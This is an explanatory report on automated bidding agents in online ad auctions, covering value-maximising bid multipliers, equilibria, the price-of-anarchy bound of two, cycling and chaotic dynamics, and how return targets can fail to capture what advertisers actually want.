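# How Faithful Bidding and Negotiating Agents Can Fail the People They Act For

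## Ad auctions and the software that bids in them

A bidding agent, or autobidder, is software that buys advertising for someone else. The advertiser states a goal and some limits, for instance as many sales as possible for at most $1,000 a day, and the agent uses these to set a separate bid in each of the many auctions where websites and search engines sell ad space. Economists call the advertiser the agent's principal, meaning the person or firm the agent acts for. Research on these agents has found that an agent can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a result its principal would have rejected. Researchers have studied this problem in most detail for ad auctions, where exact models and theorems are available, so this report covers ad auctions before AI agents that negotiate prices or contracts.

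### The sale of an ad slot

When someone opens a web page that has room for an ad, an auction for that space runs while the page loads. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the steps. The publisher, who controls the space, announces a free slot to a supply-side platform, a company that sells space for publishers, and passes on a cookie that identifies the visitor. The supply-side platform can add other data it holds on that person, such as past behaviour or demographics, and offers the slot on an ad exchange. Demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers, submit bids there, and the winner's ad appears on the page. This trade in single ad views emerged in 2009, according to *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025). Large companies such as Meta and Google have since been taking over the work of both kinds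 of platform, so one company may both run the auction and supply the software that bids in it.

Suppose three advertisers bid $5, $3 and $2 for a slot. The $5 bidder wins in both of the common auction formats, but she pays the runner-up's bid of $3 in a second-price auction and her own bid of $5 in a first-price auction. In the second-price auction, her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. If the slot is worth $5 to her and she cares about the money left over, she can do no better than to bid $5. A lower bid would save nothing and might lose the slot, and a higher bid could only win her slots that cost more than they are worth. Economists call this kind of auction truthful because bidding one's true value is the best strategy. In a first-price auction, a winning bid of $5 would cost her all that the slot is worth to her, so she does better to guess what the others will bid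 and go slightly above the highest of those bids, which here is $3.

First-price and second-price auctions are both in wide use. Google's ad exchange moved to first-price auctions in September 2019 (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025, *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*), but *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) still treats the second-price rule as the standard case. Sellers can also set a minimum price, which works like one more competing bid.

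### What advertisers enter instead of bids

Under the older system, an advertiser entered one bid for a whole group of search terms and revised it by hand. But ad slots under the same search term differ greatly in value. A search for "road bike" is worth more to a bicycle shop when the person searching is about to buy. The shop can't know this during the auction, but a platform can estimate it from its data. Google introduced Smart Bidding, which sets each bid by the estimated likelihood of a sale or sign-up, in 2016, according to the trade site PPC Land.

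Advertisers now enter something closer to a brief. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical one, which is to get as many clicks as possible while spending at most $1,000 a day and paying at most $2 per click on average and $10 for any single click. Instead of a cost per click, the advertiser may set a target cost per sale or a target return on spending, which also counts how much each sale is worth. These targets are the same limit in different units. For example, a shop that will pay $20 per sale is asking for at least one sale for every $20 it spends. Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* describes refinements that include a tolerance around the return target, which lets the agent try less obvious searches, and a total budget for a few days or weeks instead of a daily one.

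Figures on how many advertisers work this way come mostly from the companies that sell the tools, and they measure different things. Google's *Nespresso boosts direct-to-consumer revenue by leveraging AI-powered Search campaigns*, an undated marketing page, reports that more than 80% of Google advertisers use automated bidding. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper, also give a figure above 80%, but for the share of online advertising traffic. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that more than 30% of customers' spending on Search ads now goes through AI Max or Performance Max. Those products automate targeting as well as other parts of a campaign, so the figure leaves out advertisers who automate only their bids. PPC Land reported that Meta's automated Advantage+ campaigns passed an annual revenue rate of $75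 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025. None of these figures measures the share of all ad spending that bidding agents control, but they all indicate that automated bidding is the normal case, and *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) treats it as such.

### The agent's problem and its bidding rule

Most of the theory uses a single formal statement of the agent's task, which Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, set out in a survey of the field. Number the slots that come up during a campaign j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let vⱼ be the value of slot j to the advertiser, pⱼ the price the agent would pay for it, and xⱼ equal 1 if the agent wins the slot and 0 if it does not. The agent then has to

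maximise Σ xⱼvⱼ

subject to Σ xⱼpⱼ ≤ B and Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ · Σ xⱼpⱼ.

B is the budget, and τ (tau) is the return target, so the total value won must be at least τ times total spending. Both limits apply to the whole campaign, so an expensive slot is allowed as long as cheap ones make up for it.

Payments appear in the agent's limits but not in its goal. An agent with this goal is a value maximiser, which wins as much value as its limits allow and does not count money saved as a gain. A profit maximiser (called a utility maximiser in the papers) instead maximises Σ xⱼ(vⱼ − pⱼ), value minus payment. Economists usually assume that firms want profit, but *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for building agents that maximise value. Firms often fix an advertising budget in advance and then try to get the most out of it. An advertiser can check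 afterwards whether an agent met a target, whereas checking that it made the largest possible profit requires knowing what would have happened under other bids. And few advertisers can say what a click is worth in dollars. These are sensible reasons for choosing a simpler goal, but the advertiser still cares about money.

An invented example illustrates the gap between the two goals. A bicycle shop's agent can bid on four ad slots sold in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the highest competing bid.

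| Slot | Value to the shop | Price | Value per dollar | Running total of value | Running total of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $4 | 2.50 | $10 | $4 |
| B | $8 | $5 | 1.60 | $18 | $9 |
| C | $6 | $9 | 0.67 | $24 | $18 |
| D | $4 | $10 | 0.40 | $28 | $28 |

A profit maximiser buys A and B and makes a $9 profit. A value maximiser with a return target of 1.25 and plenty of budget also buys C, because the three slots together bring $24 of value for $18, a return of 1.33. It doesn't buy D, which would lower the return to 1. The shop makes more sales, but its profit falls to $6. With a target of 1, the agent would buy all four slots and the profit would be zero.

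To do this the agent needs only one number, a multiplier k, and it bids k · vⱼ on every slot. With k = 2 the bids in the example are $20, $16, $12 and $8, which win A, B and C and lose D. One number is enough because, under the second-price rule, the agent's own bid does not change the price it pays. The agent can therefore treat prices as fixed, and it does best under either limit by buying slots in order of value per dollar, highest first, until a limit stops it. (A slot at the border may not fit exactly, which matters little among thousands.) If it stops at a value per dollar of 1/k, it buys every slot for which vⱼ/pⱼ is at least 1/k. These are the slots whose price is at most k · vⱼ, which are the same slots that a bid of k · vⱼ wins.

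Aggarwal and colleagues derive the size of k from linear programming. If one rescales the values so that the return target equals 1, then

k = (1 + α_T) / (α_T + α_B),

where α_T and α_B measure how much more value the agent could win if the return target or the budget were looser by one dollar. With a return target alone, α_B is zero and k is 1 + 1/α_T, which is always above 1. The agent bids more than each slot is worth, and its profits on the cheap slots pay for its losses on the dear ones. A tight budget makes α_B large and pulls k down, often below 1. In first-price auctions the whole argument breaks down, because there the bid is the price. To win slot A for as little as possible the agent should bid a cent over $4 whatever the slot is worth, and no fixed multiple of value will give it that bid and the right bid on slot B too. Many agents bid in proportion to value all the same.

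In practice the agent doesn't know the prices in advance, so it has to find k as it goes. Suppose it has a budget of $1,000 for 10,000 auctions, an average of ten cents each. The agent lowers its multiplier slightly after an auction that cost more than ten cents, and raises it after one that cost less or that it lost. If it overspends in the morning, it bids lower in the afternoon, so the budget lasts the day. The return target works in a similar way. The agent raises k to buy more while the value it has won exceeds what the target requires, and lowers k when the value falls short. Lucier and colleagues' algorithm keeps one multiplier for each limit, bids with the smaller, and updates both after every round.

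Such methods can come close to the best possible result. For a value maximiser with both limits, Aggarwal and colleagues report an algorithm whose expected shortfall against perfect foresight grows at most with the square root of the number of auctions, so four times as many auctions mean only about twice the shortfall. An agent that bids this way is very nearly faithful. A faithful agent does as well as it can by the goal and limits its principal stated, given what the other agents do. Faithfulness in this sense does not depend on who built the agent or who profits from it, and it does not require the agent to guess at anything the principal left unsaid.

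### When many agents bid at once

The square-root result assumes that values and prices come from a fixed distribution. But the price an agent pays is another bidder's bid, and that bidder is usually an agent too, adjusting its own multiplier. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of multipliers where no agent could win more value within its limits by changing only its own. (Likewise, the instructions that principals give are in equilibrium when no principal would gain by changing only hers.) *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* defines an equilibrium as one multiplier per agent together with a rule for who gets what, which may involve chance because bids can tie.

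Real agents may never reach an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues studied agents with only a return target, each of which raises or lowers its multiplier in proportion to its slack. They proved that a suitably arranged set of second-price auctions can imitate a broad class of physical systems as closely as one likes. One of these is Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour, in which a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially. The arrangement is delicate and unlikely to occur in a real market. But they also found chaos with just two agents and two slots when the agents adjust in large enough steps, which is harder to dismiss. An equilibrium is best read as a description of where the agents' incentives balance, and it may be of little use for predicting tomorrow's bids.

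The usual measure of how well the market does as a whole is liquid welfare, the sum of what all the principals would be willing and able to pay for what they receive. Each advertiser contributes either her budget or the value she won divided by her return target, whichever is smaller. If the bicycle shop has a budget of $20, a return target of 1.25 and slots worth $24, it contributes $24/1.25 = $19.20, which is within its budget. It actually paid $18, and payments can never exceed liquid welfare while the agents respect their limits. Researchers prefer this measure to a plain sum of values because an advertiser with $20 to spend cannot be expected to outbid others for slots worth $1,000 to her. The price of anarchy measures the loss from agents bidding against each other, and is the best achievable liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium.

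### Four grounds for rejecting an outcome

Liquid welfare measures how well the market does as a whole, so it can miss problems for a single principal. Even with a faithful agent, she may end up worse off than if she had not taken part, or another instruction might have served her better. The agents may settle on one equilibrium when both sides would have preferred another. Her agent may also keep within every limit she set and still act against what she really wants.

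An advertiser who pays more than she gets would have done better to stay out of the auctions. A return target of at least 1 prevents this if the values correctly measure her gain in dollars and the predictions behind them are right. A budget alone doesn't prevent it. If only slots C and D come up one day, an agent with a $20 budget and no return target buys both, paying $19 for $10 worth of sales, and it has done well by its instructions.

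The owner of the bicycle shop with the target of 1.25 has no such complaint, since her shop made $6. But if she had entered 1.5, the agent would have bought only A and B and the shop would have made $9, so her instruction fell short. In hindsight, some other setting would almost always have done better, so a fair test of her choice should consider only what she could have known when she made it. The comparison also assumes that rival bids stay the same. If the other agents respond to her change and their principals then revise their own instructions, choosing instructions becomes a game among the principals, called the metagame.

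The objection about equilibria is the least familiar. Suppose two shops bid in second-price auctions for two slots, each with a return target of 1 and no budget limit. The first shop values slot X at $10 and slot Y at $6, and the second values them the other way round. If both agents use a multiplier of 1.1, each wins its shop's better slot and pays 1.1 × $6 = $6.60, so each shop keeps $3.40. If both use 1.6, each wins the same slot but pays $9.60, and its shop keeps 40 cents. Both pairs of multipliers are equilibria, because an agent that took both slots would pay $17.60 in the first case and $25.60 in the second, for slots worth $16 together. Agents that start with equal multipliers and follow the slack rule move towards the higher prices. Each has value to spare and raises its multiplier, which raises the price the other pays, until at a multiplier of about 1.67 each shop is paying $10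 for a slot worth $10. Both shops would rather have stayed at 1.1, but the seller prefers higher multipliers, since it collects $13.20 at 1.1 and $19.20 at 1.6. Liquid welfare is $20 in all these cases, because it counts what the principals would be willing to pay and ignores how much of it they keep.

The last objection concerns wishes that never reached the agent. In the table, the agent paid $9 for slot C, which was worth $6 to the shop, and the return target allowed it because the target applies to the average. An owner who assumed that every ad would pay for itself would be annoyed to find this out. She could have prevented it by capping each bid relative to the slot's value, if she had thought of it and the software had offered that option. Other wishes are harder to express in a form with three or four fields. The owner may want new customers, for example, while the agent advertises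 to her regulars because that is cheapest. The number of sales and the cost per sale would both look good, so she would discover the problem only by looking beyond the campaign's statistics, for instance at who her customers are.

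## How faithful agents lose value between them

In the last example, the two shops' agents drove up each other's prices, but each slot still went to the shop that valued it more. The higher prices only moved money from the shops to the seller. But even when every agent bids as well as its instructions allow, a slot can go to an advertiser that values it less than another does, and then the market as a whole loses value.

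### Two slots and two equilibria

Two advertisers, A and B, bid through agents in second-price auctions for two slots. Each has a return target of 1 and no budget limit. Slot 1 is worth $10 to A and nothing to B. Slot 2 is worth $10 to B and $1 to A. Liquid welfare is highest, at $20, when A gets slot 1 and B gets slot 2. The table compares two pairs of multipliers.

| | A's multiplier 10.5, B's 1 | A's multiplier 1, B's 1.2 |
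|---|---|---|
| Bids on slot 1 | A $105, B $0 | A $10, B $0 |
| Bids on slot 2 | A $10.50, B $10 | A $1, B $12 |
| What A gets | Both slots for $10 | Slot 1 for nothing |
| What B gets | Nothing | Slot 2 for $1 |
| Liquid welfare | $11 | $20 |

Both columns are equilibria. In the $11 equilibrium, A's agent already has both slots, and it meets its target because it pays $10 for slots worth $11. B's agent could win slot 2 only by bidding above $10.50, but it would then break its target by paying $10.50 for a slot worth $10. In the $20 equilibrium, B's agent has the only slot that is worth anything to B. A's agent could take slot 2 by bidding above $12, but it would then pay $12 for two slots worth $11 together.

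A's agent can afford slot 2 in the $11 equilibrium because it gets slot 1 for free, and the $10 surplus from slot 1 covers the $9 loss on slot 2. A profit maximiser would not buy slot 2 at that price, because buying it leaves A with $1 instead of $10.

The loss is larger if slot 2 is worth only v dollars to A, where v is less than 1. A's agent then needs a multiplier above 10/v to outbid B's $10, but it still pays only $10, and the two slots are worth 10 + v dollars to A. The best allocation is worth 20/(10 + v) times as much as this equilibrium. This ratio is 1.82 at v = 1 and 1.98 at v = 0.1, where the multiplier has to exceed 100. As v shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches 2 but never reaches it, because at v = 0 no multiplier would let A's agent outbid B's.

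Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) gave the first example of this kind in *Autobidding with Constraints*. In their version, too, one advertiser makes a surplus on a slot that suits it and spends that surplus on one that is almost worthless to it. The ratio is (2 − ε)/(1 + ε²), which also tends to 2 as ε approaches 0.

### Why the loss stops at half

An auction format's price of anarchy is the highest figure that any market using that format can approach. The example shows that it is at least 2 for second-price auctions, and Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that it is at most 2.

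The proof is short if the agents have return targets but no budgets. This version follows *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026). We first rescale each advertiser's values so that every return target equals 1. It is then reasonable to assume that no agent uses a multiplier below 1, because an agent that raises its multiplier to 1 wins only extra slots that cost no more than they are worth.

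The bound of 2 holds only under the assumption that losing agents still bid at least what a slot is worth to their advertisers. Suppose a single slot is worth $1 to one advertiser and $100 to another. If the first agent bids $200 and the second bids nothing, the first wins the slot for free, and the second would have to pay $200 to take it. Neither agent can gain by changing its own bid, yet 99% of the possible value is lost.

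A slot is correctly placed if it goes to the advertiser that values it most. Let C be the total value of the correctly placed slots, and let D be what the misplaced slots would have been worth to the advertisers that value them most, so the best allocation is worth C + D. Let W be the value the agents actually win and P their total payments.

- C ≤ W, because the correctly placed slots are part of what the agents win.
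- D ≤ P. On every misplaced slot, the advertiser that values it most lost with a bid of at least its value, and the winner pays at least that bid.
- P ≤ W, because each agent's payments stay within the value it wins.

Together these give C + D ≤ W + P ≤ 2W, so liquid welfare in equilibrium is at least half of the best possible. In the $11 equilibrium, C, D and P are each $10 and W is $11.

The 2019 theorem also allows any number of spending limits, including budgets. Budgets complicate the argument because an advertiser's contribution to liquid welfare is capped at her budget. Even a slot that goes to the same advertiser in both allocations may count for a different amount in each.

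The same inequalities show that the value lost on a misplaced slot is at most the amount its winner overpays, because the winner pays at least what the slot was worth to the advertiser that should have had it. A's agent overpays $9 for slot 2, and the market loses exactly $9. An agent with a return target of 1 must offset every dollar it overpays with surplus from slots it bought for less than their value. The market's total loss therefore cannot exceed the surplus that agents make on correctly placed slots.

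This gives a better bound for markets with strong competition. If the winner of every correctly placed slot pays at least 80% of what the slot is worth to it, the surplus is at most 20% of C, and the best allocation is worth at most 1.2 times the equilibrium. Minimum prices close to the advertisers' values help for the same reason. A loss near half requires slots that one advertiser values highly and hardly anyone else bids for. Searches for a shop's own name may be an example. The shop's agent might buy them for very little and spend the surplus outbidding a camping shop for people looking for tents.

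### Other auctions and other agents

In first-price auctions, the outcome depends on whether an agent can choose a separate bid for each slot. If A's agent must use one multiplier for both slots, it needs a multiplier above 10 to outbid B's $10 for slot 2, but it would then pay over $100 for slot 1. An agent that pays k times the value of everything it wins has a return of 1/k, so a target return of 1 rules out any multiplier above 1. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) proves that agents following the slack rule in a first-price market of many small slots all settle at a multiplier of 1. Each slot then goes to the advertiser that values it most, so liquid welfare is as high as it can be, although the seller collects all of it.

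But a single multiplier is a poor way to bid in a first-price auction. If A's agent bid separately on each slot, it could offer one cent for slot 1 and $10.01 for slot 2 and win both for $10.02. B's agent would have to pay more than $10.01 for a slot worth $10, so the $11 outcome is an equilibrium again. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, the price of anarchy for value maximisers with return targets is 2 when bids are separate, so more capable agents make the first-price guarantee worse.

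The same survey gives a bound of about 2.19 for first-price markets in which some agents maximise value and others maximise profit. This is surprising because the bound for profit maximisers alone is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. One explanation is that a profit maximiser in a first-price auction bids less than the slot is worth to it, so an agent that takes the slot may pay less than the value it displaces, and the step D ≤ P fails. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also studied agents between the two types, which subtract only a fraction of their payments from the value they win. The bound stays at 2 as long as no agent's fraction exceeds 0.79, then rises to about 2.18 as the largest fraction approaches 1.

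Budgets can weaken the first-price guarantee much more. In *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints*, Liaw, Mehta and Zhu (2023) proved that with both budgets and return targets, the price of anarchy can equal the number of bidders. Suppose ten advertisers compete for one slot, each with a budget of $1 and a value of $10 for the slot. A lottery would give each a one-in-ten chance, worth $1 on average, so its liquid welfare is $10. An auction gives the slot to one advertiser, whose contribution is capped at her budget, so its liquid welfare is $1. The comparison with a lottery makes this a harsh test. The bound returns to 2 if no advertiser values a single slot at more than her whole budget, a mild condition when one ad view costs a few cents.

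The same limit of one half applies where an advertiser can win several slots on one page, as when a phone maker advertises three models in one search on a shopping site such as Amazon. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an equilibrium always exists in such auctions when each agent uses one multiplier for all its products. It also proves that the price of anarchy is exactly 2 under both of the usual payment rules.

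Their example of the two rules has three slots. The second gets 70% as many clicks as the first, and the third gets 50%. One advertiser bids $10 and $8 per click for its two products, and the other bids $15 and $6. The slots go to the bids of $15, $10 and $8, in that order. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule extends the second-price auction to several slots by charging each advertiser what its presence costs the others. Without the first advertiser, the $6 product would have had the second slot, worth 0.7 × $6 = $4.20, so the first advertiser pays $4.20 for its two slots. The generalized second-price (GSP) rule charges the next-highest bid from a different advertiser for each click, so the same two slots cost 0.7 × $6 + 0.5 × $6 = $7.20.

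Suppose instead that the first advertiser's true values are $5 and $4 and its agent bid double them, while the other agent bid its true values. The second slot should then have gone to the $6 product. Under VCG, the first advertiser's payment of $4.20 exactly covers the value the other advertiser lost, just as A's $10 covered what B lost. Under GSP, the first advertiser would pay $7.20 for slots worth $5.50, so with a return target of 1 its agent would have to bid less. Dütting and colleagues had to show in general that the value won plus the payments is at least the value of the best allocation. The bound of 2 then follows as before.

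### Which equilibrium the agents reach

A good equilibrium is of little use if the agents don't stay in it. In the $20 equilibrium, A's agent has $10 of slack and neither gains nor loses by raising its multiplier a little. If it follows the slack rule, it will keep raising its multiplier as long as the value it wins exceeds its payments. A's bid on slot 2 sets the price for B, so that price climbs from $1. Once it passes $10, B's agent is over its limit and lowers its multiplier until A's agent outbids it. The agents stop with A's multiplier at 11 and B's at 1.1. Both now bid $11 for slot 2, but A's agent holds it, and A pays $11 for two slots that are worth $11 to it.

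Some researchers build this behaviour into the definition of equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues use a definition by Juncheng Li and Pingzhong Tang, in which an agent with slack must use the highest multiplier the system permits. If that maximum is above 10, the $20 outcome isn't an equilibrium under this definition, and A's agent takes slot 2 in every equilibrium.

Paes Leme and colleagues found a similar drift in a market with two evenly matched advertisers. One values two slots at 2 and 1, and the other values them at 1 and 2. If their agents' multipliers start out exactly equal, they rise together to 2, where each advertiser pays 2 for the slot it prefers. But if the first agent's multiplier is slightly higher, the second advertiser pays slightly more for its slot, so its agent has less slack and raises its multiplier more slowly. The gap widens until the first agent's multiplier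 is at 2 and the second's is at 1. The first advertiser then has both slots, which are worth 3 to it and cost it 3, while the best allocation would be worth 4.

The two shops in the previous section are in the same position. Their agents both reach a multiplier of 1.67 only if they start with equal multipliers. Otherwise one shop ends up with both slots, and liquid welfare is $16 instead of $20. Which shop gets them depends on a small initial difference unrelated to how much either shop values the slots. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two agents in a market of many small slots always converge to some equilibrium, provided their multipliers don't grow without limit.

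With three agents, the multipliers may never settle. In another market from the same paper, three advertisers are arranged in a circle, and each values its own slot at 2 and the next advertiser's slot at 1. Suppose agent 1 raises its multiplier. This makes agent 2's slot more expensive, so agent 2 loses slack and lowers its multiplier. Agent 3's slot then becomes cheaper, so agent 3 raises its multiplier. That makes agent 1's slot more expensive, so agent 1 lowers its multiplier again. An equilibrium exists with all three multipliers at 2, but the agents keep cycling. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated this market, varying the values slightly to avoid ties, and different random starting points all led to the same permanent cycle.

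The outcome depends on the number of agents in the circle. Each agent responds to its neighbour by moving its multiplier the opposite way. In a circle of three or five, a change in one agent's multiplier therefore comes back reversed, which keeps the multipliers cycling. In a circle of four, the change comes back in the same direction and grows until the multipliers alternate between high and low. Cycling doesn't necessarily waste value. In the circle of three, as long as no agent's multiplier is more than double that of the agent whose slot it bids up, every slot stays with the advertiser that values it most and only the prices change.

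The payment rule also affects whether the multipliers settle. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated two linked circles of three agents, with a price that mixed the winner's own bid and the runner-up's. The multipliers kept moving under a pure second-price rule but settled once the winner's bid made up more than about 15% of the price. Every agent had to use a single multiplier, so the test doesn't show that agents with separate bids would settle too.

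Multipliers can also move chaotically rather than in regular cycles, as the previous section described. Earlier researchers had used the two-agent market in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* to show how second-price auctions waste value. In related examples, Anagnostides and colleagues connected the movement of the multipliers to the logistic map and the Ricker model, two standard equations for animal population growth. Even a platform that knew every value and every agent's rule could not predict a chaotic market's multipliers far ahead.

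### Steering the agents to a better outcome

A platform might try to compute the best equilibrium and start the agents there. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that computing it is NP-hard, even if the platform would accept an equilibrium only slightly better than half as good as the best one. Unless P = NP, no method can do this for every market in time that grows polynomially with the market's size. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a market has any equilibrium that keeps noticeably more than half of the best liquid welfare.

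The proof turns a known hard puzzle into an ad market. The puzzle is to label the points of a network so that as many links as possible satisfy given rules. For each link, the market contains an advertiser much like A, with one slot that suits it and another that should go to someone else. If the labels satisfy the link's rule, a rival bids up the price of the first slot to nearly its full value, which leaves the advertiser's agent no surplus to spend on the other slot, so that slot goes to the right advertiser. If the labels break the rule, the first slot is almost free and the agent uses the surplus to buy the other one. A satisfied link therefore adds about 2 to liquid welfare and a broken link about 1. It is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which every link can be satisfied from those in which only a few can.

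Finding some equilibrium in these markets is easy, so the only difficulty is finding a good one. Anagnostides and colleagues also considered agents that never settle but do raise their multipliers after a long period of surplus. For these agents, it is NP-hard to find a course of bidding that always comes within a factor of about 1.23 of the best one, which is a lower barrier. Both results rule out a general procedure that a platform could apply to every market, including markets built to be difficult, but an ordinary market may be much easier to steer.

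The guarantee of one half doesn't depend on reaching an equilibrium, because the proof above never used the fact that the agents had stopped adjusting. As long as no multiplier is below 1, the best allocation is at every moment worth at most the value won plus the payments. Under the slack rule, as Paes Leme and colleagues point out, an agent's accumulated slack equals the change in its multiplier. Since the multiplier can't fall below 1, the agent can't build up a large overspend. The agents' average payments can therefore exceed the average value they win only by an amount that shrinks towards zero over time. If the agents adjust smoothly, they keep at least about half of the best liquid welfare on average, even if their multipliers cycle forever.

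Lucier and colleagues proved the same guarantee for agents that also have budgets and that learn only from the results of their own bids. Their proof requires all the agents to run the same algorithm, which is a strong condition in a market where several companies supply bidding software. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a result by Giannis Fikioris and Éva Tardos in which agents with budgets may use different algorithms, as long as each does at least as well as the best single multiplier would have done in hindsight. The bound is 2.41, so the agents achieve at least 41% of the best liquid welfare.

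### What the guarantee is worth

Every market keeps at least half of its possible value, but this is a worst-case bound, not an estimate of what a typical market loses. Anagnostides and colleagues are not reassured by a factor of 2 in an industry where global spending passed $1 trillion in 2024. The bound doesn't imply that half of the value of that spending is lost, though, because only markets with an unusual combination of cheap slots and badly misplaced ones come close to it. Two evenly matched advertisers lost a quarter in the example with values of 2 and 1, and a fifth in the example of the two shops.

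Measuring the loss in a real market would require knowing what each slot was worth to every advertiser, including those that did not win it, and platforms have only predictions of these values. Field measurements seem to be lacking for this reason, and the available evidence comes from simulations. *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023) compares three auction formats on synthetic data. First-price auctions produced the most welfare, followed by GSP and then VCG, whether agents used one multiplier or several. Letting agents vary their multipliers more from slot to slot lowered welfare in first-price and GSP auctions and made no difference under VCG. The ranking agrees with the theory for agents with a single multiplier. For agents with separate bids, the theory does not rank first-price and VCG auctions, because the worst case is 2 for both, so the simulations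 add new evidence there. Synthetic auctions reflect the assumptions of the people who generate them, so the result is better evidence of which format does best than of how much real advertisers lose.

The guarantee does very little for a single advertiser. In the $11 equilibrium, B gets nothing, although liquid welfare is 55% of the best possible. If there were 98 more slots worth $10 each, and all of them went to the advertisers that value them most, liquid welfare would be $991 out of a possible $1,000, and B would still get nothing. An auditor who looked only at total welfare would have no reason to investigate.

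Lucier and colleagues' algorithm does protect each advertiser individually from an agent that learns badly, because the agent's regret per auction shrinks towards zero. Regret is the amount by which the agent's result falls short of what other bids could have achieved, given how its rivals bid. B's agent has no regret in the $11 equilibrium, because any bid that won slot 2 would have cost more than the slot was worth, so this protection doesn't help B. B's agent is perfectly faithful, and B's complaint is about which equilibrium the two agents reached.

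A ceiling on multipliers would give B firmer protection. If no agent may bid more than five times its advertiser's value for a slot, an advertiser whose agent bids at least full value keeps every slot it values at more than five times what anyone else does. A's agent could then bid at most $5 for slot 2, and B would get the slot for $5 or less. The ceiling would not help advertisers whose values are closer together, such as the two shops, because their multipliers never rise above 1.67 and one of them still ends up with nothing.

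## When the instruction leaves out part of what the advertiser wants

B lost its slot because A's agent outbid B's, but A may also have reason to complain. In the $11 equilibrium, A's agent meets its return target, but buying slot 2 cuts A's profit from $10 to $1. Whether A should mind depends on what it wants from its advertising, and a return target alone doesn't specify that.

### Average and marginal return

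The average return is the total value won divided by the total paid, which for A is $11/$10, or 1.1. The marginal return is the extra value from the latest purchase divided by its cost, which for slot 2 is $1/$10, or 0.1. A return target limits only the average. An advertiser who wants profit should stop buying once the marginal return falls below 1, because each further dollar then brings back less than a dollar. If A wants profit, it would object to buying slot 2.

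Some advertisers would not object to paying $10 for one more sign-up. Suppose A is a clinic that uses a public grant to sign people up for vaccinations and has to return whatever it doesn't spend. The clinic would rather have 11 sign-ups for $10 than 10 for nothing. A young company whose investors judge it by its number of customers may have the same preference. But even the clinic would object if spending the $10 on leaflets could bring in five more people. The marginal return matters to anyone who has another use for the money, and Google's *Optimise for marginal ROI instead of average ROI* recommends that advertisers who divide their spending between several channels optimise for it.

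It is hard to tell how many advertisers really want volume. *The Landscape of Auto-Bidding Auctions* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes value maximisation as "becoming the prevalent objective in advertising markets", and *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) cites evidence from Google's ad exchange that advertisers work within return limits. But a firm that wants profit may also state a return target if the software offers nothing closer to its aim, so a firm's instructions are weak evidence of what it wants.

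Varian (2009), then Google's chief economist, advised advertisers who set their bids by hand to raise a bid when a click was worth more than the incremental cost per click, and to lower it when a click was worth less. Suppose a low bid gets 100 clicks for $100 and a higher bid gets 120 clicks for $150. The average cost per click rises only from $1 to $1.25, but the 20 extra clicks cost $2.50 each. If a click is worth $2, the higher bid lowers profit from $100 to $90.

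Following the rule can also mean spending more. Lawson (2014), a marketing director at Google, argued that an advertiser who wants profit shouldn't tie its bids to a budget or a target cost per sale, because a higher cost per sale can come with enough extra sales to increase total profit. Google earns more when advertisers take this advice, but the reasoning is sound.

A return target replaces this rule with an average. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* gives the example of a 500% target, or $5 of sales for each dollar spent on ads. A shop that keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods would earn an average of $1.25 per ad dollar, but its last few ad dollars might earn far less.

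A stricter target helps only while prices stay the same. In the bicycle shop's table of four slots, slot A cost $4, and a target of 1.5 gave the highest possible profit, $9. The next table changes only the price of slot A. Slot B is still worth $8 and costs $5, and slot C is still worth $6 and costs $9.

| Price of slot A (worth $10) | Slots the agent buys with a target of 1.5 | Shop's profit | Profit from buying A and B |
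|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | A, B and C | $10 | $13 |
| $4 | A and B | $9 | $9 |
| $8 | B | $3 | $5 |

Buying A and B is best for the shop in every row. When slot A is free, its surplus offsets the loss on slot C. When slot A costs $8, the agent passes up a $2 profit because buying it would lower the average to 1.38. The owner would have to change her target whenever the price of her best slots changed, but she uses an agent to avoid tracking those prices.

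### Complex wishes and two numbers

Many advertisers want something more complicated than profit or volume. A repair shop that can handle 20 bicycles a week gains little from a thirtieth customer, and a firm short of cash is more reluctant to spend its tenth thousand dollars than its first. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) studies what happens when such advertisers can give their agents only a budget and a maximum bid.

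In the model, an advertiser's gain is V(clicks) − C(payment), as long as she can afford the payment. Each extra click adds no more to V than the one before it, and each extra dollar adds at least as much to C as the one before it. C can stand for what the money would have earned on another advertising platform. In the metagame, each advertiser chooses what to tell her agent, which can be a budget, a maximum bid or both. The agents then compete in first-price auctions, each using a single bid multiplier. For any set of stated limits the agents have essentially one equilibrium, so an advertiser can in principle work out what each instruction would bring her.

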